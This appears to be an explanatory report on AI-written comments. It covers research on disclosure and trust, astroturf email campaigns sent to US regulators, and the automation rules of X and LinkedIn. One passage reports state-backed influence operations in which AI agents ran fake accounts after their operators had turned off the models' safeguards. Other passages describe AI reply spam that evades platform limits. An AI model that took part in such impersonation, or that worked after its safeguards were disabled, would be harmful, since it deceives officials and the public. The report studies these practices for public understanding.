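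In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, people who thought their partner was using more AI-suggested replies saw that partner as less cooperative and more dominant. Actual use of the suggestions made the language more positive. Someone who doesn't use AI can therefore be viewed less favorably for seeming to, while someone who uses it unnoticed benefits from the more positive language. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) found commenters on OpenAI's video platform Sora who doubted that the other commenters were human.

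Readers' suspicion depends on whether they think they are seeing a mix of human and AI writing. In a 2019 experiment that Joos and colleagues describe, Jakesch and others showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Readers trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less when they believed the set was mixed, but not when they believed AI had written every profile. Jakesch called this the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that Amazon is such a mixed environment, since readers can suspect any title, and the same is true of LinkedIn or X.

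### Credit the writer did not earn

AI help can make the person whose name is on a text look better when readers don't suspect that AI was used. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals for *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). An AI model then wrote a second version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, a few bullet points or the full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

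When the same writers used AI, readers rated them 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme in their views. The odds that readers took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but 63 per cent of the time they preferred the AI version for explaining their opinion. Readers could therefore still get an inaccurate impression of a writer's view when the writer had agreed with the text and approved it.

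The distortion was smaller when the person supplied more. Across the 20 qualities rated on a 100-point scale, impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only a rating, 10.2 when it had bullet points, and 5 to 6 when it had the writer's full paragraph. Helen's edited draft began as a note, similar to the bullet points, so Tom could be quite wrong about how sure she is, even if her comment passes all three tests of authenticity.

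These impressions affected what readers did. In one follow-up, each reader received 20 pence and could pass some of it to a paragraph's author. The amount passed was tripled, and the author could return part of it. Readers passed 1.6 pence more to authors who had used AI. In another follow-up, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Where it had changed little, trust rose only slightly and persuasion did not rise significantly.

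Joos and colleagues found no such advantage. Their readers trusted original and altered posts equally, probably because the models mostly polished finished posts, whereas Röttger and colleagues often had AI compose a paragraph from very little. One of Joos's prompts did tell the model to add an idea that the original lacked. Readers trusted those posts more than posts the model had only refined, although no one had checked the added idea. The "six weeks" in Helen's reply is the same kind of invention, and it probably makes her sound better informed.

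### What happens when people disclose

Disclosure should remove unearned credit, and it does reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on how people respond when someone admits to using AI. The tasks included communications, data analysis and art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 people took part, and they consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use.

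Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that the audience sees AI use as a less proper way to do the work. Rewording the disclosure, making it mandatory, or telling the audience about the AI use beforehand didn't prevent the loss. It was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but it did not disappear.

The label can do this regardless of the text's quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes an older experiment in which readers preferred news articles labeled human-written to identical ones labeled computer-written, even where the computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility in a blind test. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults judged an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, but that the label had few wider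 effects.

Labels seem to do much less to reduce a message's persuasive effect. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one argument, attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rise differed by 0.1 points between the AI-label and no-label groups (confidence interval about −1.7 to +2.0), so the label could have removed at most a modest part of the effect. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't missed it.

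People can trust someone less and still accept their argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people thought an adviser less competent after learning that AI had written the advice, but were just as willing to use the advice. In another experiment it reports, an AI label made arguments significantly less persuasive, so the finding of Gallegos and colleagues isn't conclusive.

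The finding may not apply to personal comments at all. Gallegos and colleagues tested general arguments backed by evidence, which a reader can assess without knowing who wrote them. Helen's reply to Tom, "We tried this in 2023", contains no argument. He believes it because he thinks Helen was there and is telling him about it, and an AI label casts doubt on both. Labels therefore probably matter more for testimony than for policy arguments, though the study didn't test this.

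### What readers would like to know

The label "AI-generated" alone could describe an edited draft or a comment the named person never saw, and readers may assume the latter. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites work by Altay and Gilardi that linked distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done everything. A magazine producer LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed minor AI edits to images for this reason, fearing that people would scroll past.

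LeeYouk built a feed in which creators state how, where and why they used AI in an image, then tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers on posts about a war. Creators mostly chose to show why they had used AI, either alone or together with how. Of the 15 viewers, 14 said the information helped them decide how far to trust an image, but it often didn't make them trust it more. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the image. One viewer said, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", even when the publisher admits it. The study is small and concerns images, where people worry more about fabricated evidence than about whether the person posting made them.

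People who use text-based networks also distinguish between uses of AI. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, two networks with a reputation for hostility to AI. They presented seven scenarios, including AI that turns bullet points into a post and AI that only corrects spelling. Whether participants accepted AI usually depended on the technology, how a network introduced it and what people used it for. Møller and colleagues similarly recommend clear labels for text copied straight from AI, but perhaps none for a draft that someone revised with its help.

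A useful label for a comment could be based on the three senses of authenticity. If Helen's label reads "AI wrote this from my notes, and I revised it", Tom learns that the view and some of the effort are hers. From "My agent found your post and wrote this, and I approved it", he learns that she may not have read the post. From "My agent posts for me", he learns that she may not know the conversation exists. More accurate wording might not prevent the loss of trust in Helen, since reframing the disclosure didn't help in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

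### Disclose or stay silent

Helen therefore has a reason not to disclose her use of AI. Let d be the trust she loses by disclosing it, e the trust she loses if someone else exposes her, and p the chance of exposure. If she stays silent, she loses p × e on average, which is less than d as long as p is below d/e. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party damages trust more than disclosure does. If it does twice as much damage, for example, she loses less by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. For a single 24-word reply the chance must be far lower than that, since readers recognise AI text poorly and the wording doesn't show whether she approved it.

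The risk of exposure accumulates for someone who gives an agent standing permission to reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one of thirty is exposed is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. That chance passes 50 per cent at 69 replies, which an agent posting thirty a week reaches in just over two weeks. One exposed reply would also make people doubt the others, including any that Helen wrote herself.

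There are better reasons to disclose than the fear of being caught. Tom is about to spend time asking Helen about six bad weeks that may never have happened, and he might not if he knew how the reply was written. The trust penalty shows that many readers consider AI use relevant, so a writer who stays silent keeps trust that those readers would withdraw if they knew. LeeYouk makes this point about images, arguing that lower trust may be the right response to learning how someone made a picture. Silence also harms people outside the conversation, as the cover letters showed, because readers who can't identify AI text start to discount everyone's writing.

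But an honest user of AI can fairly complain that a crude label misleads readers too. If readers assume a comment was fully automated, a person who dictated her own opinion and had a chatbot tidy the grammar loses trust she deserves. She might disclose more readily if this loss of trust shrank as AI use became common, but the University of Arizona's *being honest about using ai work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether it will shrink.

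Labels also affect how readers judge unlabelled comments. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI content, and *Beauty Is Human* (2026) notes that the usual justification for such rules is the need to prevent deception. But according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after the labelling policy has been explained to them. LeeYouk's summary of *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI images, reports that the labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI ones.

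Unlabelled comments deserve some of this extra trust. Suppose AI writes 30 of every 100 comments on a site and half of those carry a label. People wrote 70 of the 85 unlabelled comments, so an unlabelled comment is 82 per cent likely to be human, up from 70 per cent before labelling. A reader who treats a missing label as proof of human authorship will still be wrong about more than one unlabelled comment in six. The 15 unlabelled AI comments are also unlikely to be a random half of the AI comments. A consultant who files comments in other people's names has a strong reason to omit the label, so his forgery may look more trustworthy than an AI draft that someone edited and honestly labelled.

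## Campaigns that use AI to imitate public support

Three American campaigns from 2025 may resemble the case of the consultant who files a comment in Helen's name. In each, officials received a wave of messages about an energy or air-quality decision, and some of the people named as senders said they had sent nothing. Campaigners and news reports have linked all three to AI. The evidence of false names is fairly good in each case, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages in any of them.

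### The gas appliance rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. As Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would still have allowed gas heaters, but with a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. They would also have set manufacturers a target for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 per cent of heater sales in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

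More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote. An item on the board's agenda usually gets fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer when the newspaper asked who paid for the campaign.

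Klink and CiviClick had been quite open about the campaign itself. In a sponsored article in a trade magazine, Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference" and that CiviClick had guaranteed a certain result and reached it early in both rounds of outreach. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each person who responded sent one email, about 4 per cent of those contacted responded. That rate seems possible for a list of people already interested in advocacy, so the number of emails alone is weak evidence of forgery.

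Klink told the Los Angeles Times that the district had done a poor job of informing residents about the cost of the rules, and that CiviClick made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. Clevinger later told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial.

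District staff also had reasons to be suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several emails appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. The platform may send its users' mail this way, but the shared address made the senders harder to check.

### What five replies can show

The district wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email, and three said they knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

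Suppose first that these five were a random sample of all the named senders, and let p be the share who would deny sending anything. A standard way to find the range of plausible values is to rule out any p that would make the observed result too unlikely. For the lower limit, the probability of three or more denials in five must be 2.5 per cent:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

This gives a lower limit of about 15 per cent. The same calculation for three or fewer denials gives an upper limit of about 95 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

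Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because the five people chose to reply. Someone who never wrote the letter sent in her name has more reason to answer than someone who remembers sending it. If only 17 of the 172 names, or 10 per cent, were false, the district would still have got the same result if three of those 17 people and two of the other 155 had replied. The bias could also run the other way, because an invented person can't reply and someone who has never heard of the rules might mistake the district's message for spam. Without any assumption about the 167 who didn't reply, the share of false names could be anywhere from 2 to 99 per cent.

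The check supports the claim that some residents' names appeared on emails they did not knowingly send, but it can't show whether there were dozens of such emails or thousands. The district said that it had too few replies for a definite conclusion. Others have made claims that three denials don't support. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments", and Mary Nichols, a former head of the state's air regulator, wrote of a "flood of fake comments" in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*.

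A larger survey would be of limited help. A hundred replies would narrow the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way if the people who replied were a random sample. But at the district's response rate, it would have to contact more than 3,400 people to get a hundred replies, and 97 per cent of those people would still not answer. CiviClick's records would probably be more useful, if they show when each person agreed to send an email and from which device.

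Only someone with legal powers is likely to obtain those records. In February 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and 22 state and local officials joined them in March. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. Nichols was still asking for one in April, and none seems to have been announced since.

### The Bay Area emails

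The evidence of false names is stronger for a much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a report reproduced in Caltrain's *Correspondence as of March 13, 2026* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle examined 85 emails sent to the chair of the Bay Area Air District in November and December 2025. The emails asked the district to study the economic effects of each new regulation before adopting it. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include oil companies, ran the campaign through a coalition it had created and hired a software company, Speak4, to provide the platform.

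Ten people named on the emails told the Chronicle that they had not sent them or agreed to the use of their names. "This was forged," said one of them, a Navy veteran named Anthony Clewis. If the ten remember correctly, at least 12 per cent of the emails used someone's name without permission. The share could be higher, because some people didn't reply.

The Council denies submitting letters for anyone. Its spokesperson, Rufus Jeffris, said that a letter could start only when someone entered a name, email address and postcode and pressed "Send". He also said that Speak4 did not use AI in this campaign, although the company advertises "AI-powered custom letters". His account and Clewis's could both be true, because the form he describes does not check that people enter their own names. A volunteer or paid recruiter could have entered other people's details. The Chronicle could not establish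 how the disputed names got onto the letters.

The emails look like ordinary form letters. The Chronicle sorted all 85 into five templates, and 29 used the most common one. Users of the form could change the text, but the campaign supplied the initial statement.

It is also unclear who paid for the emails. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, several months after the 85 emails. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. The payment shows that a company with an interest in the district's rules supported the Council, but not that it funded the emails.

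### The pipeline in North Carolina

In July 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by the energy company Williams. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes them as nearly identical. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com". When two commissioners replied to the senders, constituents said they had not sent anything and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

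Williams gave two accounts of how the emails came about. A company representative told Soraghan that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, where they could check the draft first, and that someone "might forget they submitted a letter". But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that outside groups had organised the emails. When Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to this particular message, Atchie answered that they opt in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure".

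Atchie's answer describes something close to standing permission. A resident who once ticked a box supporting reliable energy might later be named as the author of a letter about 24 miles of pipeline that she had never seen. Her denial that she sent it and the organiser's claim that she opted in could both be true. Some of the denials in California might have a similar explanation. But a general opt-in doesn't mean the letter expresses her view, since some of the named senders had never heard of the pipeline's operator, according to the board's chair, Don Martin.

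The platform was again CiviClick. Clevinger said an unnamed third party had used it on behalf of Williams. He said his company doesn't run campaigns for anyone and called it "a conduit." Williams suggested CiviClick could supply contact details for each sender, but Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about that. As in Southern California, the people best placed to prove that the senders consented have not published any proof.

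### False names before language models

Campaigns put false names on public comments at a much larger scale before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*, several broadband companies hired marketing firms, called lead generators, that submitted more than 8 million comments, about a third of the total. That is around 400 times as many as CiviClick delivered in Los Angeles. The firms often used the identities of real people, some of them dead, and generated the comments with software.

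Smaller cases followed the same pattern. NCLCV's *South of the Border* describes emails to South Carolina legislators that impersonated voters and supported a utility takeover. The emails came through an online system of prewritten messages set up by an energy industry group, which said it had known nothing about the fakes. These campaigns needed only a list of names, some stock text and an agency that accepted whatever it received, so they could be run without a language model.

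The first demonstrations with AI-written text came soon afterwards. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reports an experiment by a researcher named Weiss, who had software write comments and submit them to a federal website. The site eventually blocked one of his internet addresses but did not detect the others. Weiss concluded that human readers could not tell his comments from the rest. Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023) reports that the White House office that oversees regulation was by then considering guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments.

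AI mainly adds variety to these campaigns. Copying one letter 20,000 times has taken almost no effort for decades, but writing 20,000 different letters at ten minutes each would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A language model removes almost all of that work. Repeated wording has been one of the easiest ways to recognise an organised campaign. The Chronicle could sort the Bay Area emails into five templates because the text repeated, and it could not have done that with 85 separately written letters.

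At least one vendor, CiviClick, claims that legislative staff are 86 per cent less likely to flag messages from its AI generator as form emails, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025). This is a marketing claim. It shows that some customers want mass emails to look individually written, but the nearly identical emails in North Carolina suggest that Williams's campaign either didn't use the feature or got little from it.

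AI can also add personal detail. If a lorry drivers' association knows that Helen lives in Leeds and manages a warehouse, its software can write a letter in her name about drivers who sleep in lay-bys outside the warehouse gate. An official would probably give that more weight than a standard paragraph, because it reads as first-hand evidence. If no drivers sleep there, the letter contains false testimony, even though Helen agreed to lend her name and supports the parking plan.

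### Supporters, victims and invented people

News coverage tends to call all of these messages "fake", whether they are campaign letters, comments falsely attributed to real people, or messages from people who don't exist. The harms differ. Clewis lost control of his own name, and whether that amounts to identity theft or fraud is a legal question. When the sender is invented, no real person's name is misused, but the official is still misled about how many people care.

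Writing to the named senders can separate supporters from people whose names were used without their consent, at least among those who reply. It works poorly for detecting invented people, because real supporters may also be too busy to reply. Soraghan describes writing to "sexdemon" and getting no answer, so it is unclear whether the name belonged to a real person.

State-run influence campaigns usually use invented people, since they seldom need the name of a particular voter. In September 2026 The New York Times reported on campaigns in which AI agents backed by Chinese models handled every stage, from creating the fake accounts to coordinating what they posted. According to the passage JamesWNeal (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the operators had in most cases turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. Such agents have no principal in the sense used here, because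 no real person's name is on the text. A rule requiring the named person to approve each post would therefore not stop them.

### Is an AI campaign letter just a better form letter?

Environmental groups run letter campaigns too. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invites supporters to send a message to the same Bay Area agency and states that their messages may enter the public record. Opponents of the North Carolina pipeline could copy a letter to the governor written by Appalachian Voices. Few people consider this dishonest. The supporter agrees with the letter and chooses to send it, and the organisation supplies the wording.

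On this view, AI changes only the quality of the letter. A supporter who may sign somebody else's paragraph should also be allowed to sign one that software has adapted to her situation, and the adapted letter might be closer to her own opinion. Fairness is another argument for allowing AI help. Companies can pay lawyers to write comments in the technical style that regulators are used to, while Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* notes that everyone else might feel unable to work out a comment's style and content. A ban on AI help would not affect the comments that lawyers write.

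The main objection is that varied wording hides coordination, as with the lorry drivers' thousand different letters. When 5,000 identical letters arrive, an official knows that an organisation wrote them and that 5,000 people were willing to sign. She can answer the argument once and note the number. Identical wording automatically discloses the coordination, and AI removes that disclosure by wording each letter differently.

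How serious this is depends on why the letters differ. If the campaign page asks Helen why she cares about lorry parking and the AI builds her letter around her answer, the official can learn something true about the people who signed from the differences between their letters. If she types only her name and the software rewords the same three arguments for each supporter, the official learns nothing from the differences, and it is hard to see any purpose for them except to stop staff from recognising a campaign. The comparison with form letters is therefore a good defence of the first practice but a very weak defence of the second.

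A campaign could answer most of the objection by adding one sentence to the end of each letter, such as "I sent this through the Lorry Drivers' Association, whose software helped write it". The official could then group the letters again. Organisers who expect grouped letters to count for less have a reason to leave the sentence out, and CiviClick presumably aims claims like its 86 per cent figure at them.

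### Whether volume changes decisions

Most of this would matter little if officials ignored the number of messages, as Cluverius found that legislators did, but the Southern California vote may be an exception. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result. Legislators are used to mass mailings, but this board normally received a handful of comments, and Klink himself said the campaign had an effect because staff "are not used to getting tens of thousands of emails".

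But the board was also under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Takemura reports that Southern California Gas and its allies had spent months urging mayors to write, testify and pass resolutions. In the weeks before the vote, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board adopted bans or penalties on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules were worried about cost. Any of these could have swayed an undecided member. The emails may have changed the outcome, but the evidence doesn't settle it, because no board member in the published accounts has publicly attributed a vote to them, and Klink and CiviClick both had a commercial interest in taking credit.

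In North Carolina, the volume of emails seems to have hurt the campaign. Besse told Carolina Political Review that he had doubted whether even four of the seven commissioners would back a resolution against the pipeline. After weeks of emails, all seven voted for one. Martin, a Republican, said that the campaign struck people as dishonest and made them wonder what else the company was telling them. The resolution lists other reasons, including safety, the environment and electricity prices, so the emails were probably only part of the explanation. The commissioners found out about the campaign by writing back to some of the senders, which is much less practical for an agency with 20,000 emails than for a county board.

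The effect is even harder to judge in the Bay Area. In spring 2026, district staff recommended delaying a separate rule on gas water heaters by a year, and Green links the recommendation to local opposition. Yet Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026) welcomed the board's decision on 13 May to move forward with its standards. The emails had asked for a general policy on economic studies, so even a delay wouldn't show that they had worked.

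People have long disagreed about whether the number of comments should matter. Brookings notes that when Congress set up the federal comment process, it didn't make clear whether agencies should consider public opinion or only look for relevant information. If agencies only want information, 20,000 versions of one argument are about as useful as one good version, and a forged name matters mostly when the letter claims first-hand experience. Forged names make the count wrong when an agency is trying to learn what the public thinks. But even without forgeries, the count would be a poor measure of public opinion, because the people who comment are the ones a campaign managed to reach.

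### How agencies are changing their checks

The Bay Area district told the Chronicle that it would stop accepting comments by email and require people to submit them through a website. The South Coast district has considered a secure portal and, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, a system that requires human verification for every submission. Its staff had also examined the emails' language patterns and metadata but had not established that AI wrote them.

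The available checks catch different things, and the simpler ones would have missed much of what went wrong in these cases.

| Check | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own web form | Bulk email from an advocacy platform | Anyone who types in another person's name |
| A postcode | Careless outsiders | Anyone with a mailing list |
| A test that a human is present | Software working unattended | A person forging comments by hand |
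| A confirmation link sent by email | Use of a stranger's real email address | A new address made for the purpose |
| Proof of identity | Most false names and invented people | Campaign letters that hide who organised them |

Speak4's page was a web form that asked for a postcode, so asking the same questions on a government website would not have protected Clewis. A confirmation link would have protected him if the email address on the letter was his and he ignored the link or reported it.

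The test for a human checks whether a person is operating the keyboard, which was not the problem Clewis had. It could turn away Helen's agent even if she had carefully read a comment on lorry parking, corrected it and told the agent to file it. Yet a consultant working through a mailing list by hand would pass every time.

Stricter checks also deter some honest commenters. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, told Planning Magazine that online comments let people with caring duties, disabilities or shift work take part, and that fear of data leaks can put some of them off. She prefers light checks such as postcodes, which are also among the easiest to defeat. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who has pressed for an investigation of both California campaigns, worries that new safeguards will discourage people from commenting and calls the situation "a race to the bottom".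 Nader Afzalan, who studies community feedback at Berkeley, suggests verifying people privately but letting them comment anonymously in public. That would protect commenters from strangers, though they would still have to trust the agency with their details.

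## What platforms allow and how they enforce it

Platforms are better placed than agencies to control AI comments. An agency that receives a public comment usually sees a name, some contact details and the text. A social network can also see which program submitted the comment, how soon after the post it arrived and what else the account did that day, and it can hide the comment or suspend the account within hours. But platforms' rules target different things, so a reply that satisfies one rule may break another on the same platform.

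*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected policy pages from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025 and found explicit rules on AI content at 27 of them. Of these, 25 applied existing rules, such as bans on spam and impersonation, to AI content, and 18 had rules or practices for labelling it. Only five restricted AI content that was otherwise acceptable.

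Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition includes any picture, video or sound that AI has modified, while Pixiv, a site for artists, counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI. If these definitions were applied to text, TikTok's would cover an opinion that Helen typed and a chatbot tidied, but Pixiv's would not. X and LinkedIn have tightened their rules since the survey, so it is a better guide to the general pattern than to those two platforms' current rules.

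### What a rule can regulate

A platform can regulate the software that posts a comment or the AI that writes it. X restricts replies submitted by outside programs, even if a person approved them. The review site Yelp forbids people to use AI even to revise reviews they post themselves. A platform can also object to the absence of a human, as X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, did in July 2026. LinkedIn focuses on the quality of the text and shows generic comments to fewer people. Some rules require a label. For example, X expects automated accounts to identify themselves.

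The table shows how one rule of each kind applies to Helen's reply to Tom, assuming she posts the edited draft by hand and her agent submits the other two.

| What the rule regulates | Example | Edited draft | Approved draft | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that posts | X's limit on replies from outside programs | Unaffected | Blocked, unless Tom mentioned or quoted her | Blocked, unless Tom mentioned or quoted her |
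| AI that writes | Yelp's ban on AI in reviews | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Absence of a human | Bier's statement about X | Acceptable | Acceptable, if one tap is enough | Unacceptable |
| Quality of the text | LinkedIn's demotion of generic comments | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Missing label | X's label for automated accounts | No label needed | Unclear | Label probably needed |

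The rules differ most on AI-written drafts that a person approves. Helen's approval matters a great deal under a rule about posting without a human involved, but very little under rules about automated submission or AI-written text, because software still submitted the reply and AI still wrote it.

### X's written rules

Outside programs normally post to X through its application programming interface (API), which lets software publish without opening the website. On 23 February 2026, X restricted replies sent through the API. As the technology reporter Cubbins explains, a program can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of that account's posts. The limit covers the free plan and most paid plans, but exempts Enterprise customers and public utility apps. It doesn't affect replies that people type themselves or automated posts that aren't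 replies.

Suppose Tom had announced his four-day week on X. He didn't mention Helen, so her agent could not have replied through the API, even if she had studied the draft for ten minutes. If Tom then mentioned her in a reply, the API limit would no longer block her agent, whether or not she had seen the new text. The limit protects Tom from uninvited automated replies, but it doesn't ensure that Helen reads anything.

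An agent with its own browser, such as a dot, could avoid the API. X's *Automation rules* (2026) forbid scripting the website and warn that it may lead to permanent suspension. Cubbins predicted that programs that send instant AI replies to popular posts would "completely fail" under the new limit. But five months later X was still finding tens of thousands of accounts with automated replies, so spammers had evidently found other routes or qualified for an exemption.

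X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, also require that the recipient of an automated reply has asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and can easily opt out. Software may not choose which posts to reply to by keyword alone, and may send only one automated reply per interaction. Anyone who runs an "AI reply bot" needs X's explicit written approval first. X's *About rules and best practices with account behaviors* criticises repeated, duplicated and unsolicited replies without limiting this to bots, so replies sent by hand can also be a problem.

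X also protects the account holder. An app must describe the types of automated action it will take and get the account holder's express consent, and connecting an account to the app does not by itself count as consent. The app must ask again if its purpose changes substantially. These conditions would stop an app from posting in Helen's name without her knowledge. But she consents to types of action, so a standing permission is enough, and the app doesn't have to show her each reply.

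X's *Developer Guidelines* require automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label on the profile, state who runs them, and link to an account that a human manages. Even an approved AI bot must not impersonate a human. These rules suit a fully automated account, such as a weather bot, much better than Helen's, where she types some comments herself and her agent writes others. The label would also mark the comments she wrote, but without it Tom has no warning that her agent wrote the others. A separate bot account would solve this, and X offers something like it to businesses, whose chat bots carry the tag "automated by @owner", according to the trade site Social Media Today. But people who use an agent to comment for them generally want the comments to appear under their own name.

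### What X's head of product said

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) quotes Bier objecting to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop". This suggests that Helen's draft is acceptable because she approved it.

The written rules make no such exception. The *Developer Guidelines* require prior approval for an "AI-powered app" that "generates and posts replies", and Helen's agent does both. She might argue that software that waits for her tap is not a "reply bot" under the *Automation rules*, but she would be risking her account. X can also give written approval to a bot that replies without any human involvement, though Bier's statement seems to condemn such bots.

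X's written rules are the safer guide, partly because Bier no longer runs the product. *Head of Product at X steps down* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he stepped down in August 2026 and stayed on as an adviser.

Bier said that most of the 42,000 accounts were posting "thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence" to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies. Some spammers had been using Grok, X's own AI, to generate replies, and X had just blocked that method. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months. Bier said that X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, whereas the same spam would have lasted for months at the old Twitter.

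It is hard to tell how much of the problem X removed. In April, Bier said X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, X would reach July's 42,000 suspensions in less than three and a half hours. The previous October, he announced that X had removed 1.7 million bots involved in reply spam. The July figure presumably covers a narrower group, but none of the three figures shows how many such accounts remained, how quickly new ones replaced them, or whether X had suspended any real people who approved each reply.

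### X's label tests

X is also developing labels for individual posts, which would suit a shared account like Helen's better than a label on the profile. Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, showed examples in New York on 10 November 2026. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the labels show whether and how someone used AI for a post. They also give the reason for the flag, so that the poster can dispute the flag and X can use disputes to improve its detection.

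A label that gives a reason is better than one that just says "AI-generated". But X assigns these labels automatically, so readers can't tell from them whether Helen supplied the point or just approved the draft. Hutchinson notes that readers may also be less willing to share a labelled post, so an author could lose readers because of a mistaken label, even if X later removes it.

### LinkedIn hides comments more than it bans people

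LinkedIn's rules look stricter than its usual penalty for breaking them. Its terms of service had already banned tools that write comments automatically, but people used them anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop — and AI Comments*. LinkedIn later added a line to its help pages about "excessive comment creation or use of an automation tool". The only penalty in the line, as quoted by Social Media Today, is that LinkedIn "may limit the visibility of those comments". LinkedIn also blocks some automated comments before they appear.

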